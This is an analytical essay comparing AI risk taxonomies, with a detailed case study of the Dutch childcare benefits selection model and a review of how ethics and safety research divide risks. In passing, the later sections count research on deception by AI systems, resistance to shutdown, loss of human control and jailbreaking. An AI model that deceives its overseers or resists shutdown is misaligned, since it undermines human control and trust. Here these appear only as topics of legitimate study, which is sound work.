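The Atlas is itself a taxonomy, which sorts risks by whether they originate in the input, during inference (when the model is running), in the output, or outside the technology. Privacy risks therefore fall into several categories. Personal information in the training data is an input risk, while an attack to find out whether someone's record was in those data is an inference risk. This arrangement suits the people who have to fix a problem, since different teams usually handle the data and the running system. The Atlas also marks whether generative AI created a risk, amplified it or left it much as it was.

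Risk Atlas Nexus, a set of free tools, stores several taxonomies, including NIST's, AIR 2024 and the MIT Repository, and records connections between their terms. For instance, the Atlas's page on hallucination links to "confabulation" in NIST's framework. The software can also suggest a program that detects a given risk or an action that NIST recommends for it. A company can add its own list and connect it to the others.

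Leaving each taxonomy intact preserves its mistakes as well as its meaning. The Atlas has separate entries for "lack of training data transparency" and "lack of data transparency", though both describe poor documentation of a model's data. Its entry for "extraction attack" opens by defining an attribute inference attack, in which someone deduces sensitive facts about people in the training data. Anyone who links another list to that entry by name may link it to the wrong risk.

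A link can also join risks that are related but different. The page on hallucination lists "overreliance", from a security group's list of risks for language models, as another related risk. The two often occur together, but a false statement is a fault in the output, while overreliance is a user's misplaced trust in it. The Atlas has a separate entry for reliance. Software that treated every link as a match would merge hallucination with overreliance. Bagehorn and colleagues record the links in a published standard format for mappings, but they do not report how accurate the links are or whether two people would draw the same ones.

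### Merging or linking

The best argument for merging the taxonomies is that a single list lets people count and compare. Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, scored 684 American federal documents against the 24 subdomains and compared the results with the experts' ratings. The documents gave less attention to finance and healthcare, which the experts considered highly vulnerable, than to public administration or national security. This comparison would have been very difficult if the scores and the ratings had used different categories. The result still calls for caution, because the documents exclude general banking and health law, and a language model did the scoring after a trial on only six documents.

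A merged list also shows what an individual taxonomy lacks. IBM's Atlas covers 16 of the Repository's 24 subdomains. The eight it misses include those for weapons and cyberattacks, competitive dynamics, and AI systems that pursue their own goals. These omissions make sense in a tool for companies that buy AI. Links alone would not reveal them, because a risk missing from the Atlas has no entry there to link from.

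Linking also becomes laborious as the number of taxonomies grows. Linking every pair among n taxonomies takes n(n − 1)/2 sets of links, or 2,701 for 74 taxonomies. Linking each taxonomy only to a common list takes 74 sets, but the list then serves as a merged taxonomy, with the same losses. For example, the Repository's environmental subdomain could link harm to animals in one taxonomy to the electricity use of data centres in another.

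The main drawback of merging taxonomies is that it replaces each author's distinctions with someone else's. The Repository reduces this problem by keeping the original wording and page number of every risk, so a reader who distrusts a category can check what is in it. However, other people can still copy the categories without the sources. Copies also go out of date. The AI Incident Database still describes the domain taxonomy as having 23 subdomains, and the announcement of the Repository's fourth version gives the number of documents as 74, then as 65 further down the same page.

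The better approach depends on whether the user needs totals. A researcher who wants to know how many frameworks mention opacity needs common categories, because links between overlapping terms cannot be added up. Maria's bank needs them less. If it already keeps its records in NIST's terms and an auditor asks about "hallucination", the bank can answer using one accurate link to "confabulation", without reclassifying anything.

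## The Dutch childcare benefits system classified under seven schemes

The faults of Maria's bank are easy to tell apart because the bank is invented, but in a real case, faults in the software may be hard to separate from the conduct of officials and the effects of the law. From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a learned model to choose which childcare benefit claims its staff should check. In the wider scandal over these benefits, the authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters, and some had to repay tens of thousands of euros.

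The most detailed official account of the software is *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021), the decision in which the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority, fined the Minister of Finance €2.75 million. The minister did not dispute the facts. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) examines the same model from a human rights standpoint.

### How the model selected claims

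Each month, the model used dozens of indicators, such as the number of children in the family, to estimate how likely each new or changed claim was to be incorrect. An employee checked the 100 highest-scoring claims by hand before the office made a decision. The model therefore flagged likely errors and did not determine who had committed fraud or who should lose the benefit.

From at least March 2016 until October 2018, one indicator recorded whether the applicant was Dutch. People with Dutch and another nationality counted as Dutch. Combined with other indicators, foreign nationality could raise the score and make a check more likely. The tax authority added the indicator based on its staff's findings in earlier checks, but the minister conceded that the indicator had no proper objective basis.

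Results from earlier checks can mislead even if every finding is accurate. Suppose that 5% of claims are wrong among both Dutch and foreign parents, and that officials check 100 claims from Dutch parents and 300 from foreign parents. They will find about five errors in the first group and 15 in the second. Three-quarters of the errors will involve foreign parents, and anyone who looks only at the errors may conclude that nationality is a warning sign. It is unclear whether this happened in the Netherlands.

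The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens objected that nationality was the wrong indicator. Foreign parents who live in the Netherlands lawfully can receive the benefit, so lawful residence would have been more accurate and less intrusive.

The model's direct reach was also limited. A hundred claims a month is 1,200 a year, or about one for every 500 households that received the benefit. At that rate, the model could have selected only about 3,200 claims while the nationality indicator was in use, and 8,400 over seven years. The state has compensated roughly 42,000 parents, an estimate based on the total and average payments in answers published by the Dutch senate (Eerste Kamer, 2026). The model may have affected more families than it selected, because an official who found one error may have gone on to investigate others.

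Amnesty International's press statement *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) describes racial profiling in the model's design and then tens of thousands of false accusations "as a result", a claim that the figures make hard to accept. Amnesty's answers to common questions, *Veelgestelde vragen over het rapport Xenofobe Machines* (2021), more carefully call the model a small but important part of the scandal.

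### What officials and the law added

Officials also used nationality without the model. From July 2013 they regularly counted claims by nationality, without any specific suspicion, and a high count could contribute to a decision to investigate. When they had a tip about organised fraud, they searched the database for details of the people involved. They ran 213 such searches between May 2018 and February 2019 and requested nationality in every one.

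In two cases in 2014, a tip led them to request data on everyone of a given nationality who had applied for a benefit during a certain period. The results included 6,074 Ghanaian and 363 Bulgarian citizens who had claimed childcare benefit. Some of these people may also have been Dutch, and the model, unlike these manual searches, would have counted them as Dutch. The tax authority argued that a shared nationality could point to organised abuse, but the regulator found nothing in the search results to support this.

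The tax authority also kept a general list of people it suspected of fraud. The law firm Holla's timeline *Tijdlijn 5 jaar AVG* (2023) records a separate fine of €3.7 million in April 2022 for this list. The authority had kept it for years without a legal basis, with incorrect data and poor security.

What happened to parents after selection depended on officials and the law. The Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), a letter to parliament, gives five criteria for deciding whether officials were biased against a parent:

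- They stopped the benefit without assessing the individual case.
- They demanded too wide a range of documents.
- They ran a "zero tolerance" investigation.
- They noticed that information was missing but did not ask for it.
- They refused or cut the benefit over the slightest irregularity.

Officials could do all of these things to a parent whom no model had selected.

The law made small errors expensive. Until October 2019, the Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, accepted that parents who had not paid their full share of the childcare costs could lose the whole benefit. Suppose a hypothetical family had costs of €13,000, a benefit of €12,000 and a share of €1,000, but paid only €700 of that share. Under a proportional rule, they would have owed about €280. Under the all-or-nothing rule, they owed €12,000. They would have owed the same amount if a perfectly accurate model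 with no nationality indicator had found their error.

### What families lost and could not find out

A couple from Nijverdal had to repay tens of thousands of euros after the tax authority wrongly labelled them fraudsters. They fell deep into debt, and they and their children developed psychological problems. Hart van Nederland's *Doorbraak voor toeslagenouders* (2026) reports that an independent investigation has linked these problems to the scandal. According to the family's lawyer, this was the first such link established in a civil case.

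Some affected families also had children taken into care. EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026) describes two sisters, aged 12 and 13, who had only recently returned home from a foster family. The government had promised to review the files of all these children, but in September 2026 the review was on hold. Without it, it is hard to know how often the benefit debts contributed to a child's removal. Other parents lost much less. A letter to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house, discusses parents who repaid less than €2,000 a year for one or two years.

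Parents had little chance of finding out why they were under suspicion. A learned model calculated the score from dozens of indicators, and according to Amnesty International, even the officials who checked the claims did not know why the model had scored a claim as high-risk. If officials noticed a gap in a parent's papers but did not ask about it, the parent might never learn what was missing.

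The regulator also had trouble establishing the facts. In July 2017 the head of the tax authority told it that the office did not use nationality to select claims for extra checks and held no data on the second nationalities of Dutch applicants. Both statements were false, and officials did not correct them until April 2019. The office had also deleted the results of some searches, so the regulator could not determine when the counts by nationality stopped.

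Deleted records do not fit any of Burrell's three sources of opacity (secrecy, technical illiteracy and complexity), because even an auditor with full access and every relevant skill could not inspect them.

Gaps in the records still affect the dispute over who was a victim. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) summarises a report by the newspaper NRC that at least 20,000 compensated parents were not victims. The state secretary called the report incorrect and incomplete. She said the records can show that the authority sent a parent a standard letter, but not whether or how the parent replied. Settling the question would require reassessing every case, which she refuses to do because it would delay the programme and alarm parents.

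### Who answered for it

The scandal brought down the Dutch government in January 2021, but its prime minister, Mark Rutte, also led the next one. The regulator's €2.75 million fine consisted of €750,000 for keeping the second nationalities of Dutch citizens, €1 million for the model's nationality indicator and €1 million for the searches. Because the regulator fined a minister for his department's acts, the fine was paid with public money and not by any individual official.

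Courts have also held the state responsible. In 2023 a court in Almelo ruled that the state had acted unlawfully towards the Nijverdal family. On 25 November 2026 a court in The Hague held it liable for harm to the children of one affected parent, as reported in Blik op nieuws' *Staat ook aansprakelijk voor schade die kinderen van specifieke toeslagenouder hebben geleden*. The ruling's consequences for other families are not yet clear. On 3 December the members of parliament van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026) put questions about the ruling to the state secretary in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*.

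The first stage of compensation is almost complete. By the end of 2025 officials had assessed more than 69,000 applications, according to a letter to the Dutch parliament. Every recognised victim receives at least €30,000. About 60% received exactly that amount, and the average was €40,400. These payments came to just over €1.7 billion, and the budget for the whole programme, including support and further damages, is €11.3 billion, according to parliamentary answers copied on berthub.eu.

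Parents had filed more than 20,000 claims for further damage by June 2026, and the government aims to settle them all by the end of 2027. Four in five parents use a private foundation, which was closing about 300 cases a month but needed to close 675, according to Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026). Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026) reports that by October the government was expected to miss its target.

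### Seven classifications of the same case

The table shows where each scheme puts four aspects of the case: the unequal treatment of foreign parents (bias), the lack of explanation (opacity), the use of nationality data (privacy) and the difficulty of determining who was responsible (accountability).

| Scheme and what it sorts | Bias | Opacity | Privacy | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford map: concerns | Misguided evidence; unfair outcomes | Inscrutable evidence | Transformative effects | Traceability |
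| Jobin and colleagues: principles | Justice and fairness | Transparency | Privacy | Responsibility |
| Shelby and colleagues: harms | Representational, allocative and quality-of-service harms | No type | Interpersonal harms | No type |
| Weidinger and colleagues (2022): risks of language models | By analogy, discrimination, hate speech and exclusion | No area | By analogy, information hazards | No area |
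| AIAAIC: harms | Human rights and civil liberties (discrimination) | No type; nearest is loss of due process | Human rights and civil liberties (loss of privacy) | No type; nearest is loss of due process |
| EU AI Act: uses, by level of risk | Duty to check data for bias | Duty to inform users; right to an explanation | Mostly left to data protection law | Documentation and quality management |
| AI Risk Repository: risks | Discrimination and toxicity (two subdomains) | System safety, failures and limitations (lack of transparency) | Privacy and security | No subdomain; split between governance failure and lack of transparency |

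Only Jobin and colleagues' list has a separate, equal category for each column, partly because an institution can breach a principle in any of these ways, whatever the cause and whoever suffers. But the nationality indicator, the manual searches and the all-or-nothing rule would all breach "justice and fairness", although an engineer could remove only the indicator.

The 2022 taxonomy by Weidinger and colleagues fits worst because the Dutch model produced scores, not text. The taxonomy's entries in the table are analogies, and a strict coder would leave the whole row blank.

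Under the AI Act, a model like this would probably be high-risk, because the Act's list includes software that public authorities use to assess claims for essential benefits. The Act exempts some systems that do preparatory work, but not if they profile people, and the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found that this model did. The exemption would therefore probably not apply, even if the tax authority argued that the model only chose files for an official to check. The high-risk duties would not cover simple database searches or the all-or-nothing rule. The right to an explanation might also be of limited use, because the authority could say that it based its decision on the official's check and not on the score.

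### Counting unequal treatment

The Oxford map separates bias in the process from discrimination in the effects, and the regulator made a similar distinction in its decision. It found the nationality indicator unnecessary, because a better one was available, and discriminatory, because foreign parents faced more checks without an objective justification. The first finding corresponds to misguided evidence and the second to an unfair outcome. In practice the two were hard to separate, because the regulator gave much the same reason for both, that lawful residence would have been a more suitable indicator.

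Shelby and colleagues' taxonomy classifies the unequal treatment by the harm it did to people. Treating foreign nationals as likely to make false claims is stereotyping, a representational harm. Losing the benefit is an allocative harm. If the model raised more false alarms about foreign parents, the extra paperwork would be increased labour, a quality-of-service harm. This last classification is uncertain because we know that foreign parents had a higher chance of a check, but not how often the checks were mistaken.

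The AI Risk Repository has separate subdomains for unfair discrimination, which covers the extra checks, and unequal performance across groups, which would cover a higher rate of false alarms. Its coders assign each risk to a single subdomain, so a document that described both problems in one entry would add only one risk to the total. The same nationality indicator could therefore count as two concerns on the Oxford map, three types of harm for Shelby and colleagues, and one risk in the Repository. These totals differ because of the coding rules, so comparing them would not show how unfair the system was.

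### Where privacy belongs

The regulator's first finding was that in May 2018 the benefits system still held the second nationalities of 1.4 million people. An unknown number of them were Dutch citizens for whom the office did not need this information. The Oxford map puts privacy under transformative effects. This category fits the regular counts by nationality, because they turned an ordinary fact about a person into a reason for suspicion. It fits unused data in a database poorly, as it did the theft at Maria's bank.

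Shelby and colleagues class privacy violations as interpersonal harms. The Repository groups privacy with security, so the insecure fraud list fits there. A coder might instead put the counts by nationality under surveillance, which is in the Repository's domain for malicious actors, but that would be awkward because the officials believed they were fighting fraud.

The regulator imposed both sets of fines under data protection law, even though it found that two of the three practices in its 2021 decision were also discriminatory. A study that sorted cases by the law behind the penalty would therefore record the whole affair as a privacy case, while one based on families' complaints would probably list debt first.

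### Whether opacity is a wrong in itself

The Oxford map has a category for opacity, and traceability applies to all its other concerns. Shelby and colleagues have no type for opacity or traceability. This may be because they classify harms, while opacity and missing accountability are conditions that allow harms to happen or continue. On this view, the harms to a family are debt, illness or the loss of a child, and opacity matters because it delays discovery and makes redress harder.

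The Dutch case is good evidence for the causal part of this view. The nationality indicator remained in use for about 15 months after the head of the tax authority gave the regulator false information, and the model selected some 1,500 claims in that time. A truthful answer might have ended the practice sooner, though the regulator would still have needed time to act. Opacity also makes compensation harder to get. Parents who ask for an individual calculation of their damage have to show that the scandal plausibly caused it, which is difficult if the records are incomplete.

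What a scheme sorts explains only part of the pattern, because the literature it draws on also matters. The Repository and Weidinger and colleagues both sort risks, but the Repository has a subdomain for lack of transparency and Weidinger and colleagues have no area for it. The Repository began with their areas and added a domain for technical failures because its source documents described so many.

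Privacy is a more serious difficulty. Storing someone's second nationality may not harm her until an official misuses it, so storage too could be called a condition that allows harm. Yet the regulator fined the minister €750,000 for storage alone, and lists of harms routinely include privacy violations. This can be defended on the grounds that people lose something when they lose control over information about themselves. But a mother who cannot find out why the state suspects her loses control over how she answers the accusation. Anyone who classifies loss of control over personal information as a harm needs a reason not to classify her loss as one too.

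The opposing view is that the state wrongs a person by refusing to explain a decision against her, whatever the consequences. Suppose the tax authority correctly reclaims €5,000 from a mother but will not say why. She has lost no money she was entitled to, but she can't check the sum, contest it or avoid making the same mistake next year.

Those three complaints are about consequences, so a defender of the first view can accept them all. To isolate the wrong itself, one has to imagine that the authority never makes mistakes and that the applicant will never apply again. The remaining argument is that a state that accuses someone owes her reasons because she is capable of answering them. Some people will find this compelling even in the imaginary case, and others will think there is nothing left to complain about. They disagree about what governments owe their citizens, and a more careful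 definition of "harm" will not settle that.

The compensation rules lend some support to the view that how parents were treated matters apart from what they lost. The five criteria for bias concern how officials dealt with a parent, and a parent who meets the test receives €30,000 even if she lost less. Her actual damage is assessed only in the second stage. But this is weak evidence, because a flat payment is also quicker to administer than thousands of individual calculations.

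If all opacity counted as harm, the tax authority's model would have harmed every household that claimed the benefit, even though most of them lost nothing, because it scored every claim and claimants couldn't inspect it. From 2016 to 2018, the authority paid the benefit to between 543,000 and 634,000 households a year, more than ten times the number of compensated parents. Tax authorities also have some reason to keep their selection methods secret, since applicants could otherwise learn how to avoid a check.

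A narrower entry avoids both problems. Opacity would remain a property of the system, and the harm would be the refusal to explain a decision to the person it disadvantages. The AIAAIC taxonomy has a similar category, "loss of due process". Shelby and colleagues could add a similar sub-type without changing their definition of harms as adverse lived experiences, since asking for years without getting an answer is an adverse experience for a parent. Their definition would still not cover a parent who never learned that her nationality had raised her score, unless the higher score led to something she noticed.

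Accountability is harder to turn into a harm of this kind, because a separate entry for it would hide that different people may have to answer for different parts of the case. The Oxford map's approach of identifying who is responsible for each of the other problems works better here. The minister answered for the nationality indicator, at least by paying a fine. Responsibility for the all-or-nothing rule is more widely shared, because officials applied it, the Council of State upheld it for years, and parliament could have changed the law.

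## How the categories changed from 2016 to 2026

The AI Risk Repository has a category for AI systems that interact with one another, and the Oxford map does not. This difference isn't evidence of a trend, because the map sorts concerns and the Repository sorts risks, so the two would differ even if the same people had written both in the same year. Better evidence comes from successive versions of a scheme that sort the same kind of thing, and from studies that apply one set of categories to papers from several years.

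| Scheme | What it sorts | Period | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford map | Concerns | 2016–2021 | None of the six concerns |
| Taxonomies by Weidinger's group | Mostly risks | 2022–2023 | Added images, audio and video, and the loss of human control |
| AI Risk Repository | Risks | 2024–2025 | Added risks from several interacting AI systems |
| EU AI Act | Uses | 2024–2026 | Added a ban on generators of intimate images made without consent |

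The Oxford map's stability says little about recent years, because its revisers stopped collecting papers in March 2020.

### From decisions about people to generated content and actions

Two conferences founded in 2018 publish much of the research on AI ethics: FAccT, on fairness, accountability and transparency, and AIES, on AI, ethics and society. *Four Years of FAccT* (Laufer, Jain and colleagues, 2022) coded 224 FAccT papers from 2018 to 2021. Fairness came up in 69% of them, and transparency and accountability in 26% each. Among the 75 papers that used an existing dataset, the three most used datasets covered people's incomes, COMPAS reoffending scores and German credit applicants. The typical case was therefore a decision about an individual, such as whether to give someone a loan.

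The papers often left out the individuals themselves. For *The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics*, Birhane, Ruane and colleagues (2022) read 526 papers from both conferences over the same years and judged whether each discussed concrete cases and named the groups at risk. They concluded that the papers' attention to marginalised groups "remained shallow". Their coding was unusually consistent, with kappas of 0.91 to 0.93.

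*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026), the best source for later years, uses language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Fairness stayed near 40% of ethics papers throughout, so newer topics did not displace it, but the kind of system under study changed. In 2020, only one paper focused on race dealt with generative models. In 2025, 37 did, more than half of that year's ethics papers on race. The count relies on keywords and is approximate, but the change within this single concern is large.

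Studies that start from generative AI are weaker evidence. *Mapping Trustworthiness in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that publications on trust and ethics in this field rose from three in 2019 to 1,434 in 2024. In *Ethical Concerns of Generative AI and Mitigation Strategies*, 26 of the 39 studies date from 2023. A search for papers about language models was bound to find few from before the models became popular, and it cannot show whether older concerns shrank. *LLLMs* (2025), a survey of research on the limitations of language models, compares topics with one another. The share of preprints on bias and fairness fell from a peak near 25% to about 13%, but no topic declined significantly among papers from computational linguistics conferences.

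There is less evidence about systems that act because the change is so recent. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026), which tracks about 80,800 papers from 2017 to 2025, lists AI agents among the topics to watch from 2026 to 2028. *Who is Responsible?* (2025) also reports that agents became more prominent in research on responsible AI from 2024. The first lists of agent risks appeared at about the same time, before there was a long record of harm.

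### From weak evidence to reliability and dangerous capabilities

The Oxford map covers whether an algorithm's output is good enough evidence for a decision. Researchers who study language models more often ask whether the output is true, and whether the model behaves as intended when someone attacks it. *From Interpretability to Control* (2026) sorts the papers of a yearly workshop on trustworthy language processing. It counts no papers on truthfulness in 2021 and 2022, but 13 or 14 a year in 2025 and 2026. Papers on robustness rose from none to eight. The numbers are small and come from one workshop, but the categories are the same for all six years.

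Silva found a similar shift on a larger scale. Safety papers grew from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of all papers) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%), overtaking ethics papers, which stayed between 5% and 7%. Part of this growth follows from Silva's definition of "safety", which was based on the policies of leading AI companies and covered only highly capable systems, of which there were few in 2020.

Which papers count as safety research depends heavily on the definition. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) used a broader one that included robustness and explanation. Silva's collection contains 1,882 of the papers that Roytburg and Miller counted as safety research, but Silva's first screening put only 27% of these under safety and most of the others under reliability or general machine learning. The two studies agreed on 81% of the papers that Roytburg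 and Miller counted as ethics.

Dangerous capabilities are much more prominent in taxonomies than in conference papers. Only 28 of Silva's 2,182 safety papers (1.3%) are mainly about tests for such capabilities, biological risk, deception by AI systems or ways to control them. Counting conference papers may understate the amount of this work, since laboratories publish much of it themselves. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) includes preprints from 35 laboratories and researchers. It applies the label for new or more effective cyberattacks 40 times, resistance to shutdown 34 times, and the design of biological, chemical or nuclear weapons 21 times. These topics are established in the research but are still a small part of it.

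### The newer entries

Many recent taxonomies have entries for misinformation, labour, the environment, creative work, dependence on AI, risks from multiple agents and AI welfare. The table shows how much research two studies found on each of these topics, with bias for comparison. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh gave each paper up to three labels, so their column counts labels rather than papers.

| Topic | Silva (papers, 2020–2025) | Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (labels, up to July 2025) |
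|---|---|---|
| Bias and unfairness | 1,778 | 843 for bias in automated decisions alone |
| Misinformation | 187, with public discourse | 8 for political falsehoods made with language models |
| Labour | 58 | 53 |
| Environment | 33, with other effects on society | 35 |
| Creative work | 190, with consent and the origin of data | 16 for copyright and intellectual property |
| Dependence on AI | No category | 17 for emotional dependence |
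| Multiple agents | 19 | 138 |
| AI welfare | 1 | 3 |

A taxonomy can evidently list a subject separately even when few people study it. The figures for multiple agents probably differ so much because Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh included older work on simulated agents that learn to cooperate, which Silva's definition of safety mostly excludes.

These totals combine all years, so they don't show when each topic first appeared. Laufer and colleagues provide some evidence of the timing. They started with the headings fairness, accountability and transparency, and added "long-term impact" after reading a fifth of the papers. The most common topic under that heading was trust and disinformation. They also asked people connected with FAccT which other values the conference should address. Suggestions from the 36 who answered included sustainability, intellectual property, safety and truth. Several of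 the "new" entries were therefore already familiar concerns by 2021 but did not yet have a category.

Labour is an even older concern, since some of the guidelines that Hagendorff compared in 2019 already discussed jobs. Multi-agent risks and AI welfare are the most plausibly new categories, but few of the Repository's documents mention them.

### What happened to opacity

Transparency ranked first in Jobin and colleagues' list, which covered guidelines, and thirteenth in Hagendorff's review of generative AI, which covered scientific papers. Because the sources differ, the drop does not show a trend.

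Studies that keep their categories fixed do not show a steady decline in attention to explanation. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (2025) traced topics in 235 articles from AIES and FAccT and found that explanation and accountability were present throughout and had recently grown, while general discussion of ethics and norms had shrunk. At the language-processing workshop, papers on explanation fell to two in 2025, then rose to 13 in 2026.

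In Silva's figures, work on understanding how models function fell from 56% of safety papers in 2020 to 33% in 2025. But safety research grew so quickly that this work still rose from about 19 papers to 417, and from 0.3% to 2.1% of all papers at the ten conferences. The 56% figure is also unstable because it is based on only 34 papers.

Researchers now divide work on opacity differently. Silva's rules put explanations for affected people under ethics, the inner workings of models under safety, and after-the-fact explanations of narrower models under reliability. Over the six years, 31 papers were mainly about explanations for affected people and 761 about interpretability, the study of how models represent information and reason. A researcher who finds the part of a model that responds to career breaks has made the model less opaque to its developers, but Maria still doesn't know why the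 bank refused her. A taxonomy with one entry for opacity would count both kinds of work together.

### Three possible explanations

The categories could have changed because the technology changed, because different people began to write and read the taxonomies, or because the taxonomies began to classify different things. These explanations lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | What would support it | What would count against it |
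|---|---|---|
| New technology | Different kinds of author add a category soon after a system makes the problem possible | The problem was well known before the technology appeared |
| New authors and audiences | In the same years, different communities divide the same technology differently | The same authors change their categories for the same audience |
| A change in what the taxonomy sorts | Schemes from the same year differ according to whether they sort principles, harms or risks | Categories change while the kind of thing sorted stays the same |

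New technology best explains why taxonomies turned to generated content. Within a few years of ChatGPT's release in late 2022, European lawmakers, researchers at an AI company and scholars of racial bias had all addressed it. These groups have different interests, so a change of authors is unlikely to explain the shift across all three. Technology explains the entries for labour and the environment less well, because data centres and poorly paid data labelling existed long before chatbots. The timing also doesn't show how much of the change came from the technology itself and how much from the money and researchers it attracted.

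The concerns that papers cover also depend on who writes them and for whom. Silva found that almost half of the ethics papers at two large machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, were about privacy, while those at FAccT and AIES were spread across governance, participation and accountability. These communities were writing in the same years about broadly the same technology. Reliability and attacks also suit computing researchers, who can measure them on a model without studying the people it affects. In Silva's study, 94% of safety papers relied on automated measurements, and only 1% involved studies of people.

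Companies and governments were already publishing principles in 2018, so the order of authorship, from philosophers to computing researchers to companies and regulators, is only approximate. Weidinger's group also changed its list between 2022 and 2023, which suggests that a change of authors does not fully explain how the categories changed, although the second list was partly for a different purpose.

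Opacity seems to have become less prominent, and the best explanation is that taxonomies changed what they sort. In 2023, NIST's framework listed explainability and transparency among its characteristics of trustworthy AI, while Shelby and colleagues' taxonomy of harms had no type for either. Both date from the same year, so the difference cannot be a trend. But this explanation cannot explain changes to a list that has always sorted risks.

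### How ethics and safety research divide the risks

The clearest evidence that communities differ comes from a study by Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh that first appeared in March 2026. They compared 1,775 ethics papers, all from AIES and FAccT, with 1,780 safety papers, many of them preprints, and built a list of risks for each field. The ethics list has 60 specific risks under six headings. The safety list has 56, under seven headings according to the text but eight in the appendix table.

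The same problem often falls under different categories in the two lists. Jailbreaking is a "malicious use" in the ethics list and an "adversarial attack" in the safety list. Missing or useless explanations of automated decisions fall under "automation, access, and environmental harms" in the ethics list, while a lack of interpretability falls under "lack of monitoring" in the safety list. Ethics papers focus on whether the affected person can understand and contest a decision, while safety papers focus on whether developers can understand and control the model.

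Some of these differences come from the headings rather than the papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh adapted the ethics headings from a taxonomy that Weidinger's group made for language models, and then had to fit papers about loans or policing under them. This is probably why they put explanations beside environmental harm.

To measure overlap, one of the two researchers labelled every paper using both lists. Among papers that did not seriously engage with the other field, 17% of the labels on ethics papers came from the safety list, and 28% of those on safety papers from the ethics list. The fields therefore share more problems than their citations suggest, as 75% of ethics papers and 60% of safety papers never refer to the other field. However, nobody checked the researcher's labels against a second person's.

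Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also used a language model to score how directly each paper discussed the other field and how far it combined the concerns of both. The scores define four modes:

- Disengagement, with little discussion and little combination: 95.4% of papers.
- Compartmentalised coexistence, which places the concerns side by side without addressing the disagreements: 72 papers.
- Critical bridging, which addresses the disagreements and also combines the concerns: 59 papers.
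- Radical confrontation, which rejects the other field's position: 32 papers.

The 95.4% figure makes the division sound more hostile than it is. The study describes disengagement as a "deliberate refusal" to engage, but an ordinary technical paper with no reason to mention the other field gets the same low scores. The scoring was also difficult, and the researchers' judgements at first agreed only modestly with the model's (kappas of 0.48 and 0.38). Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after the researchers read the model's reasons and changed some of their judgements, so the later figures are not an independent check on the model's scoring.

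The wording of the safety and ethics papers has become more similar over time, mostly because the safety papers have moved closer to the ethics papers. This could mean the fields are converging, but Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh point out that AI writing tools may also be making scientific prose more uniform.

Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of collaborations in 6,442 papers from 2020 to 2025 stayed within one field. Yet 51% of authors with at least two papers had used keywords from both fields, so research teams are more sharply divided than the subjects they study.

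### Whether to join the two lists

The best argument for joining the lists is that fixing a risk on one can cause a harm on the other. Silva describes several papers that found that filters for toxic language, or training meant to align models with human values, harmed speakers of African American English. These papers all framed the harm as an ethics problem, so a team that checked only a list of safety risks could miss it. Joining the lists would also make researchers in one field less likely to reinvent the other's methods. Roytburg and Miller suggest that researchers who study accountability and those who study how to supervise very capable AI systems have much to learn from each other.

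Opponents of bringing the fields together worry about attention and money. Roytburg and Miller summarise their "distraction argument" that concern about unlikely catastrophes takes resources from people whom AI already harms. They also describe a complaint from the engineering side that calls for justice are often too vague to implement. Silva warns against absorbing research on race into safety on that field's existing terms. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh favour working on shared problems but accept that forcing the fields together could weaken both, and they leave open whether the communities should merge.

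These objections apply more strongly to merging the fields, or replacing both lists with one, than to linking particular entries, as IBM does. Suppose Maria's bank adds a filter that blocks abusive messages to its chatbot, and the filter also blocks harmless questions from customers who write in a dialect. The bank's security team would record fewer attacks, and its fairness team might see only that fewer of these customers were applying for loans. A link between the entries for attacks and unequal service would give both teams a reason to test the filter on messages in that dialect.
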